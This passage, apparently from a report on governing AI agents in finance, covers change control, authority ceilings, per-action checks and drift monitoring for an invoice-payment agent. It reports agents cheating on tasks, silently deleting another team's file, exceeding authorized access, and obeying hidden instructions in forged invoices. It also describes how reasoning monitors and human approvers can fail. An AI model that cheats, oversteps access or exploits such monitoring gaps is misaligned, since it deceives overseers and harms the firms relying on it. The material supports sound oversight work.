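A company can get those cases safely by running the agent in shadow mode, where it processes real invoices but its decisions have no effect. Staff still pay the invoices, and validators compare the agent's decisions with the staff's. At 60,000 invoices a year, the bank would collect 500 runs in about two working days, but it should continue for at least a month to include month-end invoices and rarer cases.

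The next step could be a provisional approval with strict limits. The agent might pay only established suppliers, with at most 20 payments a day of up to $1,000 each, for 20 working days. Even if every payment were wrong, the company could lose at most $400,000. The payment tool should enforce these limits, and the agent's login should expire on the last day so that the trial doesn't become permanent by default.

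### Paperwork or better outcomes

A common complaint about tiering is that it adds paperwork without improving safety. In the consultation on OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, stakeholders objected that the definition of a model was too broad and asked about low-risk uses such as summarizing documents with ChatGPT. OSFI kept the broad definition and replied that institutions should match their effort to the risk rating. Institutions may exempt models with negligible risk from most requirements, but OSFI expects them to approve and track the exemptions, so even exempt models require some paperwork.

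The complaint is strongest at Level 1, where nobody runs the agent. A Level 1 profile describes other documents and settings, although it can expose a login with too much access. Hsu and colleagues take the concern seriously and suggest abandoning the profiles if they prove expensive or don't help anyone make decisions. For Level 2, they would consider the project a success if testing surprised the institutions, for example by revealing that documented controls were not actually in place.

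Deeper testing is likely to find more faults. For example, a test with forged invoices can reveal that an agent obeys hidden instructions, which a check on ordinary outputs can't. But neither Hsu and colleagues nor Narayanan and Nagaraj measured whether agents that received deeper testing went on to cause less harm. Narayanan and Nagaraj decided in advance which agent in their simulation would fail, so their results don't show how many faults real tests would catch. Hsu and colleagues list several open questions, including which measures best predict real incidents and how many times to repeat a test.

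One company would struggle to answer these questions from its own incidents. If it had 300 agents and 2% of them caused a serious incident each year, it would have only six incidents a year to study, too few to compare different depths of testing. Companies could learn more by pooling their records.

A company can check whether its lightest test, the one-hour check, misses too much. It could pick 20 of its 180 bottom-tier agents at random and give each the two-day test meant for the middle tier, which would take about eight weeks of work. If several have serious faults, the one-hour check is too weak or the rating rule is putting agents in the wrong tier. If none do, the result is reassuring, but as many as 23 of the 180 could still plausibly have such faults.

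## Changes to tools, permissions and models after approval

Validators test an agent with a particular model and a particular set of instructions, tools and permissions. When any of these changes, the old results may no longer apply. Repeating every test after every change is impractical, so a company needs rules for deciding which changes to record, which require a new risk rating, and which require testing before the agent continues running.

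### Who makes the change

Most IT departments use change control, in which staff propose a change, someone reviews it and the department records it. This works well for changes that the company's own staff make through official channels. But an agent can also change because of something an outside company does, or because of its own work.

| Who makes the change | Examples for an invoice-payment agent | Does ordinary change control see it? |
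|---|---|---|
| The owner | New instructions, a ninth tool, wider permissions, payments without approval, a new task | Usually, except for new tasks |
| The base model's provider | A new version, or the withdrawal of an old one | Only if the provider announces it and someone passes the notice on |
| The operator of an outside tool | The business directory returns different data or changes its terms | Rarely |
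| The agent itself | It saves a note about a supplier, installs a plug-in or starts a sub-agent | Almost never |

Even the owner's changes can escape notice. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finishes testing a program and moves on to releasing it. Its model, instructions and tools are the same, so change control has nothing to review, even though a mistake now reaches customers.

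Owners can also weaken the controls around an agent by relaxing an approval rule or switching off a log. Zhang and Zhang argue that only someone with higher authority, which the agent cannot use, should be able to make such changes. Otherwise the agent might use its ordinary permissions to weaken its own supervision.

The operator of an outside tool can change the terms of use as well as the tool. Kadaboina (2026) points out in *Anumati* that two common standards for connecting agents, MCP and A2A, provide no way to notify a calling agent of new terms. If the business directory banned customers from storing its data, the invoice agent would keep storing it. Under a uniform law that most US states have adopted, an agent can form a contract that binds the company even if no employee knows about it.

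Changes that an agent makes to itself are the hardest to see. The invoice agent has no memory, but if the company gave it one, the agent might read a forged document, save a rule that a certain supplier never needs a delivery note, and apply that rule to every later invoice. Zhang and Zhang's test is whether the stored text can influence an action that needs protection. This rule can, though a saved note about date formats probably can't.

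### Outside tools that change at the same version

The best measurements of change in outside tools come from *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which examined 59 tools on 16 publicly available MCP servers, the small programs that give agents extra tools. All the tools only read information, such as weather reports, files or software documentation. The researchers sent each tool a fixed set of requests three times to see how much its answers normally varied, then repeated the requests eleven times over eleven weeks. They counted a tool as changed only if its answers moved beyond that normal variation.

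Seven of the 59 tools (12%) changed, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same. Three were weather tools that reported new weather, as expected. In three others, only the wording of the error messages changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, probably because the installation fetched a different release of a supporting library.

The remaining tool recommends pages from the Amazon Web Services documentation. Chen and colleagues scored how much its answers differed from the original ones, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). The score was 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days, and it stayed there until the end. Two other tools on the same server did not change. The researchers traced the change to the documentation service behind the tool but could not identify the cause.

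None of the seven changes looked malicious, and few would have worried a company. The rate might be quite different for the tools that companies depend on most, because the researchers chose servers from reputable publishers that required no login, and left out every tool that can change something. But the study shows that an unchanged version number is not evidence of unchanged behaviour, since a company that compared only version numbers would have missed all seven changes.

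A better check is to keep a set of requests with known answers and repeat them regularly. For the invoice agent, software could look up the same twenty companies, including several that have closed, in the business directory each morning. If the directory listed a closed company as active, the agent should stop relying on the directory, because a fraudster might be using that company's name.

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of check by secretly replacing some tools with faulty copies while an agent worked on 16 tasks. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. All the errors that the check missed came from two tools whose test requests did not trigger the faulty behaviour. The agent appeared to complete every task successfully in both cases, so a company that looked only at task completion would not have noticed the errors.

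The check that produced this result sent about 500 requests each time it verified a tool. A simpler comparison, which sent at most 32 requests and looked for exactly matching answers, protected the agent about as well. But among the 59 real tools, it flagged only three of the seven that had changed. Three of the four it missed had only one recorded request each, so a company needs a reasonable number of known answers for every tool. The company also can't test a payment tool this way with real money, so it would need a test copy from its bank.

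### How much base models differ

When a provider withdraws a base model, organizations that use it have to move their agents to another, which may behave very differently. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how often 20 models cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is an average over 25 scenarios.

Cheating here means taking a shortcut that appears to meet the goal but defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

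According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A company that moved an agent from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash would stay with the same provider but get a model that cheated almost eight times as often in these tests.

Other model changes make little difference. The UK's AI Security Institute ran three successive OpenAI models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

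Neither set of tests can predict how often an invoice agent would cheat, because the tasks are different and Gray Swan's scenarios contain opportunities to cheat that may be rare in accounts work. But the results show that a company can't judge from a model's name or maker how much an update will matter, so it has to run its own tests on the new model.

### A list of changes that void approval

The simplest response is to decide in advance which changes end an approval. Hsu and colleagues include such a list in their Agent Reliability Profiles. It works in four steps:

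1. When the company approves the agent, it writes down the changes that would void the approval and those that would require only some new tests.
2. Staff or software compare each later change with the list.
3. If a change matches, the company suspends the profile, and validators repeat the relevant tests.
4. If the agent passes, the owner issues a new profile.

Changes that would normally void a profile include a new area of work, a more dangerous type of action, the loss of an important control, new ways for agents to delegate to one another, and a new model that could alter the behaviour validators tested. In the example of the bank that buys an agent to sort out problem payments, the bank suspends the profile when the vendor releases a new model version, and the responsible committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

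A profile also expires after a set time, which is one month in both of Hsu and colleagues' detailed examples. A company with 300 agents would need 3,600 renewals a year if it renewed every profile monthly. At 15 minutes each, these would take 900 hours, or about 22 weeks of one person's time. Automation could reduce this, but an owner who signs 20 renewals in a row may not read them.

The main weakness is that someone has to notice a change before comparing it with the list. The change to the Amazon documentation tool would probably have been missed, because its operator announced no new version. Voiding a profile when a new model "can alter tested behavior" is also somewhat circular, since the company may not know whether the model can do so until it has run the tests. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one.

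### A fingerprint that suspends credentials

Software can detect some changes without relying on anyone to report them. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a digital certificate that ties an agent's access to its base model and tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj do something similar for instructions. A company could combine the two:

1. At approval, software writes the model's name and version, the instructions and the list of tools in a standard format, and computes a hash from them. This is the agent's fingerprint.
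2. The company stores the fingerprint in a certificate, and its access system accepts the agent's credentials only with that certificate.
3. Before the agent uses a tool, software computes the fingerprint again from the configuration that is actually running.
4. If the two fingerprints match, the agent can continue. Otherwise its credentials stop working until a reviewer approves the new configuration and issues a new certificate.

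If a developer gave the invoice agent a ninth tool without telling anyone, this would catch the change, and the agent would lose access at its next action.

Harmless edits to an agent cause more false alarms as its fingerprint covers more of the agent. Zhang and Zhang note that a fingerprint of everything would detect every change but reject many harmless ones, while one that covers only the tools would miss changes to the task, the instructions and the controls.

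Fingerprints are weakest for anything the company does not run itself. For a tool whose code is secret, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* computes the hash from the tool's public description, which gives its name, version and request format. The Amazon documentation tool could therefore have kept the same fingerprint while its answers changed completely. The company also relies on the provider to report the version of a commercial base model. The certificate leaves out the agent's memories so that ordinary work does not trigger a suspension, but this means a false note about a supplier in those memories would go undetected.

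### A fixed ceiling on authority

Zhang and Zhang limit what an agent can do, however it later changes. The person who authorizes the agent sets a ceiling on the effects it may ever have under that authorization. The agent starts with authority for only some of these effects. That authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only if specified evidence supports the increase.

Suppose the company wants to let the invoice agent pay small invoices without the clerk. It could proceed like this:

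1. The head of accounts sets a ceiling of $1,000 per unapproved payment, and only to suppliers already on file.
2. The agent starts with a limit of $200.
3. After three months, an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen payments. If all are correct, the true error rate is probably below 1%, and the company raises the limit to $500. It can later repeat the audit and raise the limit to $1,000.
4. If the bank reports a suspected fraud, software cuts the limit to zero at once, without waiting for anyone's approval.
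5. To go above $1,000, the company needs a new authorization, however good the agent's record is.

If B is the ceiling on an agent's authority and P′ is the authority someone proposes at a given time, the agent gets P = P′ ∩ B, the part of the proposal within the ceiling.

The auditor's independence matters because an agent's record of successful payments may come from the same system that would gain from a higher limit, and a manipulated agent could produce a very good record. Zhang and Zhang accept such records as a sign of reliability, but they argue that only the ceiling provides security when an agent can generate the evidence for its own promotion.

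The authorization also lists the kinds of change that can be made without invalidating it. The company suspends the authorization after any other kind of change, even if every action would stay below the ceiling. Replacing the base model might require suspension, because the head of accounts authorized an agent running on a different model.

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent cannot push its effects above the ceiling. Their argument is that an action's actual effects lie within the effects the agent requests, which lie within its active authority, which lies within the ceiling. The proof depends on strong assumptions. Software outside the agent's control must check every important action and have accurate information about what each action does. If a changed payment tool sent $10,000 after a request for $100, the actual effects would exceed the requested ones, and the proof would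 not apply.

Even with a perfect ceiling, the agent could still make mistakes below it, such as paying the wrong supplier $900. The ceiling is also hard to choose, because a high one provides little protection and a low one interrupts useful work. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often their approach would suspend agents unnecessarily or how much staff time it would take.

### Checks on each action

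MAS and industry partners published a proposal in July 2026 called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Hsu and colleagues describe it as a reference model for checking each action just before it happens. For a $600 payment by the invoice agent, the checks might run as follows:

1. Identity. Software confirms that the request comes from the registered invoice agent.
2. Delegated authority. It confirms that the head of accounts has allowed the agent to make payments of this size.
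3. The institution's controls. It finds that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, which under company rules requires a phone call to the supplier.
4. Risk thresholds. It compares the payment with limits on amount and frequency.
5. Decision. It holds the payment for the clerk and writes the result in a log designed to reveal tampering.

The great advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the payment. A new model, a poisoned memory or an edited instruction might produce the same bad request, and the check could stop it even if nobody knew about the change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also favours authorizing each tool call separately over granting broad trust at the start.

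They identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems. Each of the 500 forged $900 invoices in the earlier example might pass every check. For an agent that usually pays $60,000 a day without approval, a daily limit of $90,000 would stop most of those payments if the invoices all arrived on one day. A fraudster could still avoid the limit by spreading them over several months.

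To use SAFR-style checks, the company also has to route every tool through the checking software, write the rules and keep them current. Hsu and colleagues warn that institutions with many old systems may find it hard even to list every tool an agent can use. The checks also can't detect that the agent matched an invoice to the wrong order unless the company writes a rule that makes the same comparison.

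Since each approach has different gaps, an agent that can make payments needs more than one. Limits in the payment tool should come first, because they work whatever has changed. A fingerprint takes little work to add and catches unapproved edits to the company's own configuration. Staff can then use the list of changes that void approval to decide what to do about the changes they know of.

### Retesting at every model update

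Narayanan and Nagaraj have the strictest rule for base models. Their software checks the provider's current model version every hour for top-tier agents, every day for middle-tier agents and every week for the rest. If the version has changed, the company suspends the agent, discards the old record of its normal behaviour and repeats the tests for its tier. The agent returns to service only if it passes. They allow no exceptions in the top and middle tiers.

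This would take a lot of staff time at a company with 300 agents on the same base model. If 30 were in the top tier, 90 in the middle and 180 at the bottom, they would need at least 42,000 recorded runs in total. Software can carry out the runs, but people have to review 10% of them. At five minutes each, 4,200 reviews would take 350 hours, or about nine weeks of work for one person.

That estimate assumes automated tests. If specialists repeated the full validation instead, each update would take about 100 weeks of work, and four updates a year would keep eight people busy. A company that expects frequent updates should therefore automate as much of its original testing as it can.

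Suspending an agent also causes problems. The bank that pays 60,000 invoices a year handles about 240 each working day, so a two-week suspension would leave staff with about 2,400 to process by hand, and managers would press the validators to finish quickly.

Narayanan and Nagaraj are right that a company shouldn't ignore a provider's update, given how much models can differ. But the company needs to suspend every agent in the top two tiers only if the old model is no longer available. Many providers let customers stay on a fixed version for some time, so the company can keep the approved version running while it tests the new one, then switch when the tests are complete. It should ask for fixed versions and early notice of withdrawals in its contract. It shouldn't stay on an old version indefinitely, though, because the new one may resist attacks better.

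### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have a similar problem. A manufacturer may want to retrain AI that reads X-rays as it collects more images, but a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalized in December 2024, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan has three parts:

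- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make;
- a protocol for making each one, including the data, the tests and the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the FDA authorizes the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

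A company could use the same idea for agents. The approver of the invoice agent might agree in advance to let the finance systems team switch to any newer version of the same provider's model, on three conditions. The new version would have to process 500 stored invoices with no more errors than the approved version, and never attempt a payment requested in a hidden instruction. The clerk would also have to approve every payment for the first two weeks after the switch.

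Such a plan removes the wait for a decision and sets the pass marks before anyone has a reason to lower them, though it doesn't reduce the number of tests. It suits changes that are frequent and similar to one another. It would be a poor way to approve a new tool, because the approver could not know in advance what harm the tool might do.

The plan works best with fixed model versions, because a company that uses someone else's model may learn of a change only afterwards, whereas the manufacturer of a medical device decides when to retrain it. Small increases in the error rate can also add up. If the plan allowed each new version an error rate 0.2 percentage points above the last, ten updates could raise the rate from 0.5% to 2.5%. The company should therefore always compare a new version with the one it originally approved.

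### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A change made after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed.

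If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. This exception resembles the FDA's plans.

For a hiring agent that ranks job applicants, correcting a spelling mistake in its instructions would not count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act. Switching to a new base model might count if the provider had not planned for the switch and the new model ranked applicants less accurately. The Act has no separate rule for base models, so the provider has to look at the effect of each update. Providers of hiring systems normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the main cost of a new assessment is staff time rather than an outside assessor's fee.

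A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it, for example by adding a tool that scores applicants' social media posts, becomes the system's provider under the Act. The same happens if a company gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, as with the office agent that ranked applicants. The original provider must then give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

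None of this applies to the invoice agent, which is not high-risk.

### Small payments without approval

Suppose the bank changes only the invoice agent's approval rule, so that it can now pay invoices under $1,000 without the clerk's approval. The agent keeps the same model, instructions and eight tools, so a fingerprint of these would not change.

Before the change, the agent scored 8.2 in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, in the bottom tier. Impact now rises from 5 to about 8, because the agent moves money without confirmation, although the $1,000 limit keeps it below the maximum of 10. Autonomy rises from 1 to 4, because a person sees only the exceptions. The tool score stays at 13. The new score is

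R = 0.6 × (8 × 4) + 0.4 × 13 = 19.2 + 5.2 = 24.4

This score is well inside the middle tier, which runs from 15.2 to 28.5. A stricter rater who set autonomy at 5 would get 29.2, which is in the top tier.

ARC sets an agent's tier by its highest score, and this agent was already in the top tier. Its tier therefore can't rise, even if its autonomy score goes from 2 to 3. A company that retested agents only when their tier changed would not retest this one, even though it had just removed the main safeguard from 42,000 payments a year.

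ARC's original tier would at least have led to more thorough tests. After 500 clean runs, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6%, so up to 252 of the 42,000 unapproved payments each year could be wrong, worth about $90,000. With only the bottom tier's 50 runs, the upper bound would be 5.8%, or about 2,400 wrong payments worth $870,000. Fifty runs might have been acceptable while a clerk checked every payment, but they are not enough now.

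Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, by contrast, can give too little weight to a new tool. If a developer had given the original agent a tool for editing suppliers' bank details, the score would have risen only from 8.2 to 9.2, because staff can restore the old details. The agent would have stayed in the bottom tier even though it could redirect every payment it proposed. A change in any single score should therefore prompt a review, even if the tier stays the same, and some changes should lead to new tests whatever the score.

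### Choosing a response

A company can respond to a change in four ways. It can log the change and let the agent continue, or rescore the agent and test it only if a score rises. It can revalidate the agent by repeating the tests that the change could affect. Or it can suspend the agent until someone has investigated. Suspension can be partial. For example, the invoice agent could lose its payment tool but keep drafting entries.

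The choice depends largely on whether the change has already happened. If the company controls the timing, it can keep running the approved version until the tests are finished. If the change is already in effect, the company has to decide whether the agent can safely run during testing. This is usually safe for an agent that only searches the staff handbook, but not for one that sends money.

Minor changes also add up, so the company should rescore an agent after perhaps ten logged changes, even if each one was harmless. The table gives a reasonable starting point for two very different agents.

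| Change | Invoice-payment agent | Agent that only searches the staff handbook |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer confirms that an edit to the instructions only corrects spelling | Log | Log |
| The owner removes a tool or permission | Log | Log |
| The owner adds a tool that only reads | Rescore | Rescore |
| The owner adds a tool that writes or pays, or permission to do so | Revalidate before use | Revalidate before use |
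| The owner reduces human approval | Revalidate before the change | Rescore |
| Someone gives the agent a new task | Rescore, and check the legal class | Rescore, and check the legal class |
| The provider announces a new model version | Revalidate before switching | Revalidate with a short automated test |
| The provider has already changed the model without notice | Suspend payments, then revalidate | Revalidate while it runs |
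| An outside tool gives different answers to known requests | Suspend use of that tool | Log, and check the answers |
| The owner switches on memory, plug-ins or sub-agents | Revalidate before use | Rescore |
| The instructions or tools change and nobody can explain why | Suspend | Suspend |
| An approval step or log stops working | Suspend payments | Rescore |

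## Detecting behaviour that departs from the approved use

An agent can go beyond its approved use even if nobody changes its model, instructions, tools or permissions. Change control then has nothing to review, and the configuration's fingerprint still matches the approved one. To detect the departure, the company has to compare what the agent does with what the approver agreed to.

### How an agent outgrows its approval

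Users may give an agent work it wasn't approved for. Suppose employees start sending expense claims to the invoice mailbox because the agent handles them quickly. The register entry excludes staff expenses, but the agent may process the claims anyway, and each claim it pays encourages employees to send more.

Volumes can also rise. The bank's clerk originally had six hours a day to approve 240 payments, or 90 seconds for each. If the bank buys a smaller rival and the number rises to 360, the clerk has only 60 seconds for each. The agent is still doing its approved task, but the clerk's check on it is weaker.

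An agent may also start using permissions it has always had. The invoice agent's login opens every supplier's record, so the agent might begin comparing each invoice with other suppliers' prices. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents exceed the access their task authorizes when no attacker is involved. Each of its 648 tasks has a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the permitted access. In one example, an agent that only has to draft a follow-up email searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

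Of the 13 models, the six that completed more than 90% of the tasks crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of their runs, most often by collecting more data than they needed. In 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one model finished without crossing a boundary, so the shortcuts were usually avoidable. However, people who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. Every task also included a tempting shortcut, so the rates do not measure how often agents cross boundaries in ordinary work.

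The people who approve an agent's actions may stop reading them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Better code from the agents could explain both changes, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The results don't prove that approvers stop reading, but they are a reason to test whether they do.

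Approval can be a weak check even at the start. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions shown in permission prompts, depending on the permission system.

### A rating recalculated from logs

*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the November 2026 survey of trading agents, proposes basing an agent's rating on its observed behaviour. The survey lists ten signals that a firm could record:

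- the agent's stated reasoning and confidence;
- its inputs, with the time each arrived;
- the model version and settings;
- messages between agents;
- results over time;
- changes to the agent's memory;
- the purpose and authorization behind each order;
- human approvals and overrides;
- outside records, such as a broker's statement;
- whether the agent repeats its decision when given identical inputs.

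Published studies most often record reasoning and inputs. Only a handful record human interventions or outside records, which are more useful for a rating.

To rate an agent, the firm would add up these signals over many decisions: the tools available to the agent and those it used, the data it opened, the number and size of its orders, the share that people overrode, and the results. The survey found no study that rates agents this way, and it offers no formula, so the firm has to decide how the totals affect each score.

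The table applies the idea to the bank's invoice agent. The figures are invented, and the clerk is still supposed to approve every payment.

| Signal | Summary | At approval | Latest three months | Rating factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools called | Number in use | All eight | Seven; no calls to the outside business directory | Tool score |
| Data read | Supplier records opened per invoice | 1 | Up to 14 | Data sensitivity |
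| Frequency | Invoices per working day | 240 | 360 | Impact or exposure |
| Payment size | Largest single payment | $60,000 | $450,000 | Impact or exposure |
| Approval time | Median time the clerk has a proposal open | 75 seconds | 4 seconds | Autonomy or reliance |
| Overrides | Share of proposals refused | 2% | 0.1% | Autonomy or reliance |
| Type of work | Share of documents outside the approved scope | 0% | 6%, all expense claims | Impact, and possibly legal class |

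At approval, the agent scored 8.2 in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, in the bottom tier. If the clerk now approves everything without reading it, the agent in effect moves money with no confirmation. Impact rises from 5 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5, while the tool score stays at 13:

R = 0.6 × (10 × 5) + 0.4 × 13 = 30 + 5.2 = 35.2

The agent is now well inside the top tier, which starts at 28.5. If the clerk still studies unusual invoices, the agent's risk is about the same as if small payments needed no approval. That case scored 24.4, which is in the middle tier.

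The company cannot tell from the logs alone which score is right. Four seconds is too short for the clerk to compare an invoice with an order, but other software may already have made the comparison. The clerk may refuse few proposals because the agent rarely makes mistakes. Experience may also change how people supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. The company should therefore raise the rating provisionally and plant some wrong proposals to see whether the clerk catches them.

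Approval times can mislead when they include the time a proposal waits for review. Yu and colleagues found that the median time between code submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, even as comments declined. The code was probably waiting in a longer queue. A bank that timed approvals from the moment the agent made a proposal could wrongly conclude that an overloaded clerk was becoming more careful.

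Observed behaviour should be able to raise a score automatically but not lower it. For example, the agent has stopped calling the business directory, which would cut its tool score from 13 to 12 if scores could fall automatically. But the agent is now more dangerous because it no longer checks suppliers against an outside source. If a powerful tool goes unused for months, the company should remove it before lowering the rating.

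Where the records come from also matters. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Some logging software runs inside the agent's own program, while other software intercepts requests on their way to a tool. For payments, the bank should use software that intercepts requests and compare its log with the bank statement, because the agent's own log might list a payment that never went through. The agent should not be able to edit any of these records.

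### Trajectory monitoring

Totals like these can miss a change in how an agent reaches its decisions. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts approving them for different reasons, which a fraudster might exploit. They propose monitoring the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The method has six steps:

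1. Software saves the written reasoning from each approved test run, at least 500 runs for a top-tier agent. The runs must cover the agent's normal tasks, unusual cases and known attacks.
2. A separate language model turns the text of each run into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The software averages the vectors of the approved runs.
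4. It also averages the vectors of the latest 100 runs in daily use. The invoice agent would complete that many in less than half a day.
5. It measures the distance between the two averages as D = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.
6. It sets an alarm threshold by resampling. From the approved runs, it randomly draws one group of 500 and another of 100, allowing repeats, and measures the distance between their averages. It does this 1,000 times. For a top-tier agent, the threshold is the distance that only 5% of the results exceed.

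Both groups in the last step come from approved runs, so any distance between them is due to chance. The threshold therefore shows how far an unchanged agent's recent average might differ from the approved average.

A simpler calibration, which compares two halves of the 500 approved runs, causes too many false alarms because its group sizes differ from the monitor's. The monitor compares an average of 500 runs with an average of 100, and an average of 100 runs varies much more by chance than an average of 250. Chance variation in the squared distance between two averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. This is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, or 50% more, for the monitor's comparison. With the simpler calibration, about 90% of unchanged top-tier agents set off an alarm, instead of the intended 5%.

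For bottom-tier agents, which have only 50 approved runs, the simpler method instead sets the threshold too high, because two halves of 25 runs vary more than the real averages do. One bottom-tier agent in the simulation had a threshold of 0.126 under the simpler method and about 0.052 under the better one. The simpler method gave that agent only a mild warning, even though its reasoning had changed substantially.

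### The simulation and the two-stage response

All these results come from a simulation of 17 invented agents, in which no language model ran and no agent wrote any reasoning. Narayanan and Nagaraj generated random vectors of 128 numbers to stand in for the text, then shifted the vectors of seven agents to represent drift. With the better calibration, the monitor flagged all seven and none of the ten unchanged agents. The distances for the seven were 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds.

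The simulation is good evidence that the calibration works when the data behave as the method assumes. But the researchers chose a large shift for the method to detect, so the result provides no evidence that harmful changes in a real agent would shift its reasoning enough to notice. Real runs also vary in ways the simulation left out. For example, the invoice agent's reasoning might change at the end of every month because it receives different kinds of invoice.

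Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a two-stage response to alarms. If the distance is above the threshold but no more than 1.5 times the threshold, the agent keeps running while a person reads a random sample of its recent reasoning. If the distance is greater, or the review takes too long, the agent is suspended until it passes the full validation again. The time limit for a review is two days for the top tier, five for the middle tier and 14 for the bottom tier.

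This arrangement avoids suspending an agent over every small deviation, but the simulation never tested the human review because no agent's distance fell in the range that triggers it. The deadlines are also suitable only if the agent's tier is correct. The invoice agent was in the bottom tier at approval, so a warning could remain open for 14 days. In that time, even at its original volume, the agent would handle about 2,400 invoices worth $12 million.

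Another weakness is that averaging can hide a single unusual run. One run of completely unrelated reasoning among the latest 100 would typically move the average by less than 0.001, while the top-tier thresholds in the simulation were about 0.02. The method might detect a gradual change across many invoices, but it would almost certainly miss a single fraudulent payment.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

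Trajectory monitoring is useful only if an agent's written reasoning has some connection to what produced its action. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's reasoning can omit things that influenced its answer, so they treat a shift as a reason for review, not proof of a fault. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks an agent's own account as the weakest kind of evidence. In one study it covers, the facts that models said mattered in financial classification tasks did not match the facts that had driven their answers. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for oversight.

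Honest reasoning can also be uninformative. If a forged invoice fools the agent, the agent may write that the invoice matches the order and the supplier is on file, just as it would for a real one.

A test on real agent runs gives further reason for caution. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 660 runs in which an agent served simulated airline and retail customers. They judged success by the final state of the database, not by what the agent wrote. They measured how far the text of each run was from the average successful run.

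Given a random failed run and a random successful one, the method would correctly identify the failure 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting the agent's steps did better, at 72%. The best single method, at 79%, used the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a closed model usually cannot see. The results show that text can look normal when the work has failed, but the study did not directly test trajectory monitoring, because Naagarajan and Streif scored single runs and used the agent's messages.

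### Monitoring actions and outcomes

An alternative is to monitor what the agent does. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes software that records an agent's activity on a computer without relying on a language model, then measures how similar repeated runs are. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that compares groups of runs and highlights actions that are unusually common in one group for people to inspect. The bank could compare the invoice agent's runs from this month with last month's. It might find that the agent had begun opening many suppliers' records, even if nobody had thought to write a rule against that.

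People still need to judge the results. *Hodoscope* discusses coding agents that looked up the correct answer in a project's history instead of solving the problem. When the researchers asked a language model to judge such an action, the model did not flag it as suspicious. Comparing groups can also miss problems that were there from the start. If the agent has opened too many records since its first day, this month will look the same as last month, so the bank should also compare its actions with the approved scope.

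Outcomes are the strongest evidence but often arrive late. The bank might discover a duplicate payment only when it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month. A forged invoice may produce no complaint, because no real supplier is waiting for the money. The bank can look for such cases by phoning a random sample of paid suppliers, using numbers it held before the invoices arrived.

For an agent that makes payments, action records should come first because they are available immediately and the agent's explanations cannot alter them. Outcomes can then show whether the actions were right. Written reasoning is worth keeping where available because it may help an investigator work out where to look, but a normal-looking explanation should never override an alarm based on actions or outcomes.

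### Too many alerts

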